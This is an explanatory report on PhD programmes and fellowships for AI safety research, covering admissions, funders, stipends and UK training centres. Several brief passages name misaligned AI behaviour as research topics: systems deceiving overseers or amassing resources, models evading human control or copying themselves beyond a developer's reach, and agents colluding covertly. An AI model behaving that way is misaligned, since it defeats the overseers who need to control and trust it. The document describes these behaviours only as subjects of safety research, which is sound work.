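# Doctoral training and PhD fellowships in AI safety

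## How a doctorate works and how students come to study AI safety in one

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from behaving in ways people do not want, including pursuing goals that nobody meant to give them. Some researchers run experiments, testing current models for dangerous behaviour or trying to work out what happens inside them. Others use mathematics to try to determine what properties a safe learning algorithm would need.

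Rohin Shah's doctoral research at the University of California, Berkeley is an example of what one thesis can cover. Engineers often specify what a learning system should do by writing a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour. If the formula is flawed, the system learns the wrong thing. Shah looked for other ways to specify good behaviour, especially ones that take little human effort, according to a profile by the podcast Machine Ethics.

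A doctorate, or PhD, is a research degree that takes roughly three to seven years. A student earns it by producing original research under a professor, called an advisor (in Britain, a supervisor). In computer science, where much technical safety work is done, a PhD is essentially a full-time research position at a university, according to Harvard's engineering school (SEAS). It normally comes with a stipend, or living allowance.

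### From admission to thesis

American universities mostly admit students to a department and leave the choice of advisor for later. MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science (EECS), which has about 700 doctoral students, accepts outside applicants only for the doctorate, according to its *Admission Process* for September 2026 entry. The minimum degree required is a bachelor's, and students who arrive without a master's earn one before continuing towards the PhD. Professors will not discuss supervision or funding with applicants who do not yet have an offer, so the department arranges interviews and visits after admission to help students and professors find shared interests.

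At Stanford, matching a student with an advisor can take a year. In an offer letter to a computer science student, Stanford University (2026) proposed an optional rotation, in which the student would work with a different professor in each of three quarters before choosing a long-term advisor. Two professors had already agreed to host the student.

Students take courses in the early years, but passing them is not enough to earn a doctorate. In a talk for applicants at Princeton University, the speaker said that classes would not matter (the slide has an asterisk) but that the one-to-one relationship with the adviser would. New students in well-run groups often start as apprentices to a senior student or a postdoctoral researcher, then propose their own projects. They write up the results as papers, mostly for conferences, where other researchers review them. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety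 nonprofit FAR AI, points out in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024), written with Alejandro Ortega and Sean McGowan, that advisers have a stake in those papers because their peers judge them by how their students do. After several papers, the student assembles a thesis and defends it. The Princeton speaker said a doctorate takes about five years, while the electrical engineering department at Stanford University gives five to seven as typical for students entering in autumn 2027.

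Oxford requires more education before entry and allows less time for the doctorate. Under the 2026–27 terms of the University of Oxford's *DPhil in Computer Science* (DPhil is Oxford's name for a PhD), applicants need a strong four-year undergraduate degree, or a three-year one and a master's. They get an interview only if a supervisor is interested in their research. The doctorate takes three to four years. Students start on probation, and to continue they must submit written work and meet two assessors, normally by the fourth term, early in the second year. Another assessment follows within nine terms. Most students meet their supervisor about once every two weeks. The thesis, of at most 250 pages, is due four years after admission. Two examiners then question the student about it in an oral exam called the viva.

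In continental Europe, a doctorate often begins with something like a job advertisement. ELLIS, a network of machine-learning researchers across Europe, publishes a list of advisors with open positions, and its selectors for 2027 entry focus on matching each candidate with one of them. Start dates depend on the advisor and the institution. Each student also has a second advisor, usually in another country, and spends at least six months with that person. In the 2025/26 round, ELLIS admitted 121 students from 2,111 completed applications, about 6% (ELLIS, 2026).

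In the United States, an applicant who wants to study AI safety can be admitted on general promise and then look for an advisor open to the topic, but may not find one. In Europe, the applicant usually has to find a professor first, and that professor must be interested in the topic and have an opening that year.

### Who pays, and what the money allows

A doctoral student's pay usually comes from an advisor's grant, teaching or a fellowship, and often from more than one of these during the degree.

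Professors tell funders what a grant will pay for, so a student paid from that grant as a research assistant works at least partly on what the professor promised. At MIT, professors pick research assistants who share their interests. Some positions leave the student almost no choice of topic. The University of Oxford's *Fully Funded Doctoral Studentship in Theoretical Computer Science* for October 2026 came with one named supervisor and one research theme, algorithms and complexity, so a student could not have used it to study deception in language models.

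Students who are paid to teach face no such condition on their research. MIT chooses teaching assistants for their ability to teach and communicate ideas, and they decide with their advisors what to research. However, preparing classes and marking take time away from research.

A PhD fellowship is money that a funder awards to a named student. A student with a fellowship can approach a professor whose grants would not cover a safety topic, because the professor only has to agree to supervise. This makes fellowships important to a young field, and it is why philanthropic funders worried about AI have offered them. Universities also have reasons to welcome outside fellowships. Stanford University urged its 2026 admits to accept them and promised to top them up to at least what it pays its own assistants. In 2025–26 that was $14,087 a quarter, or about $42,000 over the three quarters of the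 academic year.

MIT and Stanford both promise funding for the whole degree, provided the student makes satisfactory progress. Living costs there are mostly covered, but the source of the money determines how much freedom a student has. British universities can offer a place without funding, and the usual advice is to decline such an offer. Oxford estimated living costs for 2026–27 at £1,405 to £2,105 a month on top of course fees, and it considers applicants for its scholarships only if they apply by the December deadline.

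An advisor's temperament can matter as much as the source of a student's funding. Gleave writes that a student with a hands-off advisor can work on almost any topic for three to five years, long enough to try two or more risky research agendas. He adds that many people waste this chance on low-risk, incremental work.

### Routes into safety

The most direct route is to join a group that already works on AI safety, though there are few of them. Gleave studied under the computer scientist Stuart Russell at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, with a fellowship from the funder Open Philanthropy, according to the Foresight Institute's profile of him. When a prospective applicant asked in late 2024 which universities were best for AI safety, one respondent named Berkeley, Toronto and the Boston area, and recommended choosing by advisor rather than by university.

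Many students work instead under an advisor from a neighbouring area. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours notes in *AI safety technical research* that much relevant academic research is not labelled as safety. Its examples include interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour by what happens inside it), adversarial examples (inputs built to fool a model) and backdoor learning (the study of hidden triggers that someone plants during training). A student in a computer security group could write a thesis on backdoors that would interest safety researchers, even if the advisor has never thought about catastrophic risk.

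The weakness of this route is that a student's colleagues may never ask whether a result matters for safety. Gleave thinks a doctorate is very good at teaching people to predict whether a project will work, but does very little to teach them to judge whether it matters for safety unless their colleagues care about that. To make up for this, he suggests attending safety workshops, working from a safety hub in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, or doing an internship.

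Some students change topic partway through. Shah began in program synthesis, the study of software that writes programs to meet a specification, and moved to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the start of the fourth year. The American model allows for such a switch. At Oxford the thesis is due by the end of the fourth year, so a student would have to switch much earlier, and one paid from a grant for a defined project would need the supervisor's approval and probably new funding.

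Britain also has cohort programmes, the Centres for Doctoral Training, which admit a group of students each year around a shared theme. A reader of Bilal Chughtai's *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024), a guide for junior safety researchers, listed five AI centres and put the acceptance rate at around 10%. Two of the five have themes close to safety: Safe and Trusted AI at King's College London, and Responsible and Trustworthy in-the-world NLP (natural language processing) at Edinburgh. Another commenter said that admission to a grant-funded British place depends almost entirely on the advisor's opinion, whereas the training centres have their own criteria and give more weight to grades. The centres therefore favour applicants with excellent transcripts who do not yet know any professors. The list is two years old, and the national research funder was then renaming the scheme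 "Doctoral Focal Awards", so applicants now may need to search under both names.

Other students come to a doctorate from a short research programme, a mentored placement of weeks or months that gives no degree. MATS, one such programme, surveyed 72 of its alumni in 2024. One had gone back to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project. Another had started graduate school at Oxford and was continuing research that began at MATS. Alumni of a similar fellowship at Pivotal Research have begun PhDs at Oxford, Stanford, EPFL in Switzerland and Max Planck. These examples don't show how common the route is, but they suggest that students who take it start with a topic and a mentor who can write a reference. Joining a programme partway through a doctorate can cause friction, and one MATS alumnus reported a slightly strained relationship with a PhD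 supervisor after leaving for a while to do unrelated work.

Students also come to AI safety through doctorates outside computer science. Political scientists and lawyers study how governments might regulate AI, philosophers ask what it would mean for a system to have good aims, and economists study incentives between companies and the effects of automation. ELLIS runs an interdisciplinary track that pairs a machine-learning advisor with one from a field such as law or finance. So far, only 4% of ELLIS's roughly 500 students have chosen this track.

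### One application year

Suppose an American with a four-year computer science degree and a few months in a short research programme wants to start a PhD in autumn 2027. Chughtai wrote for people in about this position, who have some research experience and no firm plan. He argues that applying has little downside and keeps the option of a PhD open. He had applied a year earlier, after a research programme and about a year of technical safety work, while quite unsure that he wanted a doctorate.

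Building the research record needed for admission takes longer than preparing the application. For a top-20 machine-learning programme, 80,000 Hours suggests something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference, plus references, probably from academics in machine learning. Many people spend a year or two as research assistants to build this record.

Chughtai advises applicants to start by reading a guide to the conventions, which can trip up outsiders, and asking three people for letters of recommendation. September is a good time to do both. Stanford University's *Graduate Application Deadlines* listed 15 September as the opening date for the 2026 forms, and MIT's open on the same date. MIT usually wants at least one letter from a faculty member who knows the applicant well, and tells applicants that it disregards character references. One commenter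 on the guide suggested giving each referee notes on specific things the applicant did while working with them. Chughtai also advises filling in each form up to the page that requests references before doing anything else, to give busy referees as much notice as possible.

Applicants next list the programmes they will apply to and, optionally, email professors. How much the emails matter depends on the country. Professors at MIT do not discuss supervision before admission, so an email cannot secure a supervisor. Oxford interviews only applicants who have an interested supervisor, so they should write early and know the supervisor's recent papers. The ELLIS application round is the earliest. Its portal was open from 1 to 31 October 2026, and referees had until 25 November.

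The applicant then writes a statement of purpose, which covers past work, research interests and possible advisors. MIT instead asks for two essays, one on research and one on the applicant's intellectual path. Chughtai recommends having a language model point out obvious flaws in the draft. He estimates the total effort at a few days to a few weeks of full-time work. One of his readers argued that people should send many applications, since each extra one takes little work after the first, but another, who had applied in chemistry, had done well by tailoring each one.

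Several of the best-known departments have deadlines in early December. MIT's is 1 December and Stanford's for computer science is 8 December, while the University of Oxford closed its scholarship round at midday on 2 December. Chughtai wrote in November 2024 that many deadlines fell on 15 December, which is still the final date for Vanderbilt University's *Computer Science PhD Program*, but anyone who planned around it in 2026 would have missed the earlier ones. Chughtai's estimate of about $80 for a typical application fee is closer to current practice at MIT, which charges $90, than at Oxford, which charged £20 for 2026–27 entry.

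Interviews take place in January and February. At Oxford they typically last half an hour, with at least two interviewers. MIT releases decisions in mid-February, Stanford sometime in February, and ELLIS in late February or March. Admitted students then visit, which is a good time to question an advisor's current students without the advisor present. Stanford held its most recent admit weekend on 13 and 14 March 2026. American departments generally want an answer by 15 April.

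Chughtai tells applicants they can wait until September to decide whether to start, as long as they are open about it with the advisor. This is a little too optimistic, because MIT treats decisions after 15 April as binding and may require a written release. Withdrawing has almost no downside until spring but loses some goodwill after that. Oxford expects its new students on 10 October 2027, almost thirteen months after the American application forms opened.

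An applicant who missed the December deadlines can still apply in spring to some British programmes if they bring their own funding. Another option is the next MATS cohort, which runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027 and would leave about five months to finish a paper and find referees before applications reopen.

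## PhD fellowships from philanthropic funders

Three philanthropic organisations have run fellowships for doctoral students working on the long-term effects of AI. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, chose its first fellows in 2018. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, launched its fellowships in 2021. The Cooperative AI Foundation, an English charity, invited its first applications in 2024. At their most generous, all three paid tuition and up to $40,000 a year for living costs. As of December 2026, none of them is taking applications for a fellowship on those terms, although Coefficient Giving still considers individual requests to fund a PhD.

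### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

Open Philanthropy's programme supported the most students. Fellows in the 2021 class received a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 for research costs, and tuition and fees each year, according to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020). Payments began in the year of selection and ended with the fifth year of the PhD, so a student selected in the third year would have had about three years of support. Students in any country could apply. Fellows in the next class would receive the same annual sums for up to five years, with possible renewal, according to Bergal's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021). Students who already had funding could also apply if the programme's mission and community appealed to them.

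Open Philanthropy's AI fellows could work on any topic within AI, not only safety. The funder looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the large-scale, long-term effects of AI a central focus of research, according to its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019). Fellows had a "broad mandate" to decide which research would be most valuable. Open Philanthropy thought AI might change civilisation as much as farming or industry had, most likely for the better but with significant risks. It wanted fellows to form a community, and planned gatherings once or twice a year where they could meet each other and other researchers.

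Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) profiles the seven fellows in the first class, whose interests varied. Noam Brown, at Carnegie Mellon University, had used game theory to create Libratus, the first AI to beat top human players at no-limit poker. Felix Berkenkamp, at ETH Zurich, wanted robots to learn in uncertain surroundings without breaking safety limits. Michael Janner, about to start at Berkeley, hoped to reproduce people's flexible problem-solving in machines. None of the profiles mentions alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. A year later the fellows included Smitha Milli, who studied how to learn people's preferences from their often irrational behaviour, but also Aidan Gomez, who was looking for ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters.

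By 2022 the balance had shifted towards alignment. Six of that year's eleven fellows described their aim as aligning AI with human values, preferences or intentions, according to Open Philanthropy. One of them, Lauro Langosco at Cambridge, named alignment as a primary research interest. The shift may be weak evidence of Open Philanthropy's own preferences, because the field had grown and the Future of Life Institute, which funded only research on existential safety, was sharing the cost of five fellows.

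Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) puts total funding for the 2018 class at about $1,135,000, while Open Philanthropy puts it at $1,245,000. Good Ventures funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. Both figures are estimates of spending over five years, and Open Philanthropy warned that future tuition and exchange rates could change its figure, so one of the totals is probably a later revision.

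The two organisations disagree about the size of the 2021 class. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) lists four fellows and about $1.0 million in funding, but profiles five people. Good Ventures records five fellows and about $1.3 million. The extra $300,000 is roughly what one more fellow would cost, so a fifth student may have joined after Open Philanthropy wrote its summary. Neither organisation explains the difference, but five is the better count because it matches both the profiles and Good Ventures' record.

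| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Share selected | Estimated total | Average per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | over 180 | under 3.9% | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | over 175 | under 4.6% | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | over 380 | under 2.7% | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 4 (Good Ventures: 5) | 397 | 1.0% (1.3%) | $1,000,000 ($1,300,000) | $250,000 ($260,000) |
| 2022 | 11 | not given | unknown | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |

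Open Philanthropy's programme chose 41 fellows over five years, including five in 2021, and committed about $9 million. It had more than twice as many applicants for the 2020 class as for the previous one, and in 2021 it accepted about one in 80. The fellowship was open to anyone in AI or machine learning, so these figures don't show how likely a student committed to safety research was to be accepted.

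The average cost per fellow varied because fellows joined at different stages of their degrees. The 2022 class was the largest but cost the least per fellow, because Adam Gleave was already a fifth-year student and the Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five others.

Open Philanthropy named no new class of AI fellows after 2022. *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, its list of fellowship grants, ended with that year as of November 2025 and included no explanation of why the classes stopped. Cassidy Laidlaw at Berkeley, a 2022 fellow, deferred the award until 2023.

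Coefficient Giving's general grant scheme, *Career development and transition funding*, may have replaced the fellowship. It covers doctorates, among many other things. Coefficient Giving says the scheme absorbed an earlier biosecurity scholarship but does not say the same about the AI fellowship, so the replacement is an inference.

### The Vitalik Buterin fellowship

The Future of Life Institute's main doctoral award is the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety, named after a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The institute runs it with another nonprofit, the Beneficial AI Foundation. The institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* lists the terms for the most recent round, which closed on 21 November 2025. They were close to what Open Philanthropy had offered: tuition and fees for five years, a $40,000 annual stipend at universities in the United States,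 Britain and Canada, and a $10,000 fund for expenses such as travel and computing. The institute could extend the award beyond five years. It also refunded shortlisted applicants' application fees for up to five PhD programmes, which would total $450 at MIT's current rate of $90.

The award was for people who planned to do research on AI existential safety, including current PhD students who could not otherwise fund such work. An earlier round also required the student's advisor to confirm support for the research.

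The institute's definition of AI existential safety has two parts. The first is analysis of the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and of the research that could make one less likely. Such a catastrophe would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential, for example by causing human extinction. A student might try to specify which properties of an AI system make this outcome more likely and find ways to measure them. Someone who argued that other researchers are working on the wrong problems would also qualify.

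The second part is technical research that, if successful, could help reduce the existential risk from very powerful AI to extremely low levels. The institute counts interpretability research to the extent that it helps people judge whether a system could behave catastrophically in situations unlike those it has encountered before. Other examples include research on giving AI systems objectives that do not reward deceiving their overseers or amassing resources, and research on protecting advanced AI from cyberattacks that would compromise its integrity.

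Research on preventing lesser harms, such as collisions between self-driving cars or racial discrimination by systems that predict reoffending, does not automatically qualify. The institute calls this work valuable but outside the fellowship's scope. Research that makes AI more capable in general, for instance by improving generative models, does not automatically qualify either. Either kind can still qualify as part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk.

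Gomez's research on scaling, which Open Philanthropy found acceptable in 2019, would probably have failed this test. A student in a computer security group writing a thesis on backdoors might have passed, but only by explaining how the results would help address dangerous behaviour in advanced systems, not just protect spam filters.

The institute lists 15 fellows: eight in the class of 2022, three in 2023, two in 2024 and two in 2025. Six of the 15 were at Berkeley. The institute gives no applicant numbers, so outsiders cannot calculate a selection rate. It also lists no class of 2026, although Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* advertised the round that closed in November 2025. The institute may have chosen nobody or may not have updated the list.

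The two programmes overlapped only for the 2022 class, when five students held both awards and the funders split the cost equally. Together, the programmes selected 14 different people that year. Open Philanthropy's programme had ended by 2023, when the Future of Life Institute selected three students. Philanthropic fellowships for technical safety PhDs had therefore shrunk to a few places a year well before the changes of 2026.

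The Future of Life Institute is not accepting applications in autumn 2026. It says it is pausing to reflect on the programme and reassess its direction, and has no timeline to share. According to its *Fellowships*, the pause covers both doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships. The institute does not mention any change for current fellows. It had already asked new fellows for a pledge about jobs at AI companies because it was worried about fellows joining them. It has not said whether that worry, money or the size of recent classes contributed to the pause, and there is no evidence that any of them did.

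The pause also affects the Future of Life Institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships*, a smaller program for social scientists and others who study US-China relations. The fellowships came with the same stipend, tuition and research money. They went to three students in the class of 2025 and two in the class of 2026, at King's College London and Johns Hopkins University.

The institute wanted these fellows to study how the two countries could reduce the risks of competing over AI, including the temptation to cut corners on safety. A student might study the history of nuclear weapons for lessons about cooperation between rivals, since earlier research had found that contacts between scientists affected whether the United States shared nuclear safety technology. Another might study whether arms control can work for military AI systems that look just like civilian ones. These topics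 would fit a politics department better than a computer science one, and the pause leaves politics students with one fewer source of funding.

### The Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship

The Cooperative AI Foundation kept its fellowship open but changed what it pays for. It supports research on problems that arise when several AI systems interact, particularly when they have different objectives. For example, two companies' AI agents might negotiate a contract or secretly collude. The foundation generally turns down research on aligning one AI system with one person, so it probably wouldn't have funded a thesis like Rohin Shah's on better ways to specify what a single system should do.

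The Cooperative AI Foundation opened its first round of PhD fellowships, for 2025, to students at any accredited university in the world. It offered up to $40,000 a year for living costs, and paid tuition as well if the student needed it. Students who already had a smaller stipend could get the difference, so someone with $25,000 a year from a university would receive another $15,000. Students with $40,000 or more got no top-up but could still have the other benefits. The foundation promised to renew the money each year, for up to three years, as long as the student stayed in the field.

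For the 2026 round, the Cooperative AI Foundation kept the $40,000 maximum but offered a living stipend only to "top candidates" (*Apply to the Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship by November 16th*). It received 240 applications, 35% more than in the first year, which implies about 178 in the first round. In February 2026 it announced 14 fellows, about 6% of applicants (*Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*). All got annual budgets for conferences, computing, wellbeing and productivity. A few, whom the foundation calls Scholars, also got top-ups of up to $40,000 a year for up to three years. The foundation described the Scholars as among the top 1% of applicants, which would be two or three people.

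Most of the fellows had already started a PhD, but two were at the short research programme MATS, one was finishing a master's in Latvia and another was still an undergraduate at Harvard. One project will search AI models for the internal mechanisms that let agents coordinate covertly. Another will build a test environment with decoy agents that try to catch other agents colluding.

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, fellows in the 2027 round will get $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 a year for wellbeing and productivity, small equipment grants, and paid travel to some of the foundation's events. The round does not cover tuition or provide a living stipend.

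| | 2025 round | 2026 round | 2027 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living costs | up to $40,000 a year, less any other stipend | up to $40,000 a year, for Scholars only | nothing |
| Tuition | yes, if required | not mentioned | nothing |
| Length | yearly renewal, up to three years | up to three years for Scholars' top-ups | one year, with possible extensions |
| Application deadline | 14 October 2024 | 16 November 2025 | 20 December 2026 |

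The change matters most to students without other funding. Under the 2025 terms, such a student could have won $40,000 a year plus tuition, enough to fund the whole PhD if it took three years. With the same proposal in the 2027 round, the student would get $7,600 in budgets and would need other funding for rent and fees. Little has changed for students with a good university stipend, because the foundation would not have paid their living costs under either set of terms.

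The foundation says that this year it will focus on supporting fellows' research through dedicated budgets and on connecting them with other researchers. It gives no reason for ending the stipends. It may want to spread its money over more people, since applications rose by 35% between the first two rounds, but this is a guess. Extensions also depend on its available funding.

Reviewers still judge the research proposal mainly on how much the results would matter to society, whether the student is likely to succeed, whether someone else would soon do similar work anyway, and whether the research could do harm, for instance by helping to build more dangerous systems. The last two criteria are less common in ordinary academic funding. The foundation asked for two reference letters in the first round, but now asks only for a CV, a two-page proposal and some short answers. The foundation hopes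 to announce decisions by the end of January 2027.

### What a five-year fellowship costs

A full Buterin fellowship at an American, British or Canadian university pays $200,000 in stipends over five years. If the fellowship also provides a $10,000 research fund every year, as Oregon State University's summary of the terms suggests, the total is $250,000 before tuition. If the institute pays the research fund only once, the total is $210,000.

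Tuition could add a great deal to the cost of a fellowship. The eight fellows Open Philanthropy chose in 2019 cost an estimated $291,000 each, including tuition, although several had already finished part of their degrees. Five full years at an expensive American university could therefore cost a funder well over $300,000.

A funder that wants more people in AI safety could pay for short placements instead. MATS, the best-known example, made its terms more generous during 2026. Its summer programme gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget for 12 weeks. For the programme starting in January 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month, which its *Frequently asked questions* confirms is $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in total. It also offers a computing budget of up to $8,000 a month, or $16,000 for technical research. If 12 weeks count as three months for computing, a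 technical fellow could use up to $48,000.

| | Buterin fellowship | MATS, summer 2026 | MATS, winter 2027 (technical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 years | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Stipend | $200,000 | $15,000 | $19,200 |
| Research or computing money | $50,000 | $12,000 | up to $48,000 |
| Total | $250,000 | $27,000 | up to $67,200 |
| Total per week | about $960 | $2,250 | up to $5,600 |

On these figures, $250,000 would pay for nine placements on the summer 2026 terms, but fewer than four on the winter 2027 terms if every fellow used the whole computing budget. The true numbers are lower because MATS also pays for housing, meals, travel, office space and staff to support the fellows. The doctoral figure leaves out tuition. A placement costs much less than a PhD because it is shorter, but it costs more per week, even without housing.

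A fellowship funds one student's research for several years, long enough to fail at a hard problem and try another. The funder takes a risk because it must choose early, often before the student has done much research, and then wait years to learn whether it chose well. If the student leaves the field, the funder can stop paying but can't recover the time already spent.

With a placement, the funder can pay for several people, see what each produces in 12 weeks, and give further support to those who do best. A technical fellow at MATS can also spend more on computing in one month than the Buterin research fund provides for a year, which matters to students who run experiments on large models but hardly at all to those who prove theorems. But the income stops when the placement ends, and even a very successful fellow then needs a job, another grant or a place on a PhD programme.

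The comparison also depends on what would have happened without the funder. MIT and Stanford fund their doctoral students anyway, so a fellowship there rarely decides whether someone can do a PhD, and much of the $250,000 replaces money that the university or the advisor would have spent. The fellowship's benefit then depends on how different the student's research would have been under the advisor's own grants. At a British university that offers a place without funding, the same award could decide whether the student goes at all, so a philanthropist who wanted to create additional safety researchers would get more for the money there.

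### What philanthropists still offer in late 2026

Neither the Future of Life Institute nor the Cooperative AI Foundation has replaced the stipends it withdrew. The remaining option is Coefficient Giving's existing career development and transition funding, which is open to applicants in any country until further notice. It has no cohort of fellows, standard stipend or fixed number of awards. Applicants propose a budget, and Coefficient Giving funds the proposals that meet its general standard. PhD students compete for this money with people seeking support for unpaid internships, law degrees, independent study and professors' sabbaticals.

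Coefficient Giving wants to fund applicants who can't find enough money elsewhere, or whose other funding comes with significant restrictions, such as limits on research topics or an obligation to teach. It may turn down a promising applicant who has equivalent support from another source. The old fellowship, by contrast, welcomed students who were already funded.

A student with an unfunded place at Oxford could easily make a case for funding. A student at Stanford whose advisor's grant paid only for research on a topic such as medical imaging could argue that the grant ruled out a thesis on deceptive language models. A student whose university funding left the topic open and required no teaching would have a weak case. Each would also have to explain how the doctorate could lead to a career that reduces the risk of a global catastrophe, though the funder accepts that such plans may not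 work out.

Coefficient Giving cites Cecil Abungu, a constitutional lawyer, as an example of a doctoral student it has supported. Abungu received a first grant in early 2020 to move into AI governance and a second in late 2021 towards a PhD on law and AI at Cambridge. Abungu, who was also working for a programme that builds expertise in AI governance in Africa, told the funder that paying for the degree without the grant would probably have meant taking on other work. The funder's list of suitable applicants for the same scheme starts with a final-year undergraduate who wants to do a master's or PhD in machine learning to reduce risks from AI.

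Applicants can apply before they have a university offer, and one application can cover several similar degrees. It includes a proposal and a personal statement of no more than 250 words each, a budget of up to half a page, a CV and transcripts. The funder aims to review proposals within six weeks. In May 2026 it began assessing applications together with BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses and has its own grants for people changing careers. The funder said this arrangement would last several weeks, and it kept the final decisions for itself. Grant recipients must report any other income or funding, and the funder may then reduce their grant.

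Coefficient Giving also issued an open call in 2026 for projects that help new people start working on risks from transformative AI. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) addressed it to science faculty and researchers, and it was not a student fellowship. A professor could have proposed a training project, but the career development scheme was a better fit for a doctoral student who only needed a stipend.

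Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. That is over sixteen times what Open Philanthropy committed to all five classes of its fellowship. Some such grants could support doctoral students through their professors' research budgets, though these students would probably have less choice of topic than the fellows had.

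## Public, university and company funding

Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute together chose 51 doctoral fellows from 2018 to 2025. Most other students who work on AI safety rely on the same sources as other computer science students: government research funds, university budgets and, less often, companies. Students who are paid to teach can choose their topic with their advisor, but governments and companies attach more conditions to their funding and may define safety differently than the student does.

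### Britain's doctoral training centres

The British government funds many doctorates through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. Some of the money goes to Centres for Doctoral Training, where students take courses together alongside their research. In October 2023, UKRI announced £117 million for 12 centres in AI, and the centres' partners promised another £110 million in cash, facilities or expertise. Most of the 12 apply AI to a field such as farming, healthcare or the environment, and only the University of York's centre focuses entirely on safety.

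The University of York's SAINTS centre plans to train 60 students, more than the two philanthropic programmes combined. About 12 start each September, and the first group began in 2024, according to *SAINTS CDT*, the university's FAQ for 2025 applicants. The degree takes four years full-time or eight part-time. Students spend much of the first six months on taught courses and teamwork, then more of their time on individual research. Some students come from law, philosophy or sociology, so York runs a programming boot camp before term for those who need it.

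Applicants to York's SAINTS CDT don't have to find a supervisor or write a research proposal first. Academics assess anonymised forms, then invite the best candidates to York for an interview and round-table discussions, where they look at how applicants collaborate. York planned to open its 2027–28 competition in November or December 2026, according to the University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)*.

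Students at York settle their topics with their supervisors after receiving an offer, within the field that UKRI and York have chosen. The topic must involve either keeping AI systems safe as they and their surroundings change or making systems safe as they gain autonomy. It also depends on which datasets and case studies are available.

Other British PhD places can give students less choice of topic. The UKRI AI CDT in Decision Making for Complex Systems, run by Manchester and Cambridge, has a taught first year and admits students to individual projects. The Safe and Trusted AI centre at King's College London and Imperial College London also listed numbered projects in its 2024 call. Even at York, a studentship outside the university's own centre can come with a set topic. AcademicJobs' *Model-based assurance of AI for safety-critical applications* advertised one such project, which involves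 building monitors that detect when an AI system has left the conditions in which its designers showed it to be safe.

UKRI pays the fees and sets a minimum stipend. From October 2026 this is £21,805 a year outside London, up from £20,780, according to AcademicJobs' *UKRI PhD Stipend Increase 2026*. The government's TechExpert pilot will support 500 new doctoral students who qualify for home fees, and the University of Oxford gives its stipend as £31,000 a year. For 2026 entry, York offered home students £31,000 and international students £21,000, a difference of £40,000 over four years if neither rate changes.

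Students on the higher stipend must do some extra work. The University of Bristol, which offers £30,000 to home students starting at one of its centres in September 2027, requires them to help with outreach and attend networking events. These duties take time but don't restrict the research topic. International students face a bigger obstacle, because centres have few places for them. York says its places for international students are limited, and the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI capped international students at 30% in 2024.

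### What York means by safety

York's approach to AI safety comes from the engineering of aircraft, cars and medical devices. The centre's original proposal, which UKRI (2023) published in summary, uses the example of an AI service that screens people for cancer. The service would have to adapt to regional differences in care and to new medical knowledge without endangering patients or worsening racial inequalities in health. A doctoral student might study how a hospital could show that such a system was still safe after retraining.

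McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call this kind of work "downstream" safety in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Ibrahim Habli directs York's centre, and John McDermid was on the team that proposed it. Downstream engineers start with a hazard in a particular setting, such as a syringe pump giving the wrong dose. They trace the faults that could cause it, perhaps a sticking valve, and add controls until the risk is acceptable. They then write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment.

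The safeguards a humanoid robot needs depend heavily on the setting. In a care home, it might touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can use. In a factory, the people most at risk from the same robot would probably be maintenance staff, who would need a way to switch off its autonomy before approaching it.

"Upstream" safety concerns what a general-purpose model can do before anyone has chosen a use for it. The model might speed up AI research, evade human control or help someone make a biological weapon. Google DeepMind's safety framework sets thresholds for several such abilities. McDermid and colleagues point out that these abilities are neither hazards nor failures in the engineering sense, and that downstream engineers would not judge an ability's risk without knowing how people will use it.

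This is the main difference between York's definition and the Future of Life Institute's definition of AI existential safety. If a model copied itself beyond its developer's control, engineers would have no defined environment to analyse, and every component might be working correctly. Safety engineers do study systems that are dangerous even when they work as intended. McDermid and colleagues see upstream safety as closest to that work, but know of no proposal for an underlying science of upstream safety.

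A York student could write a thesis on preventing collisions between self-driving cars, but that topic would not automatically have qualified for the Future of Life Institute's fellowship. A thesis on keeping people in control of increasingly autonomous systems would fit York's second theme and might have satisfied the institute too. York does not ignore the other tradition, since its suggested reading includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that two later co-founders of Anthropic co-wrote. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) similarly argues that much technical AI safety research counts as safety engineering, but that defining the whole field that way would exclude some of its projects.

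When UKRI announced the centre, Habli told the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that funds safety research, that existing methods meant there was no need to start from scratch. This argument is more convincing for a system that reads scans in one hospital than for a general-purpose model. Frontier AI companies have nevertheless borrowed engineers' methods. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, calls for a safety case at one level of its deployment controls, so a York graduate who can write one may also have a useful skill for upstream work.

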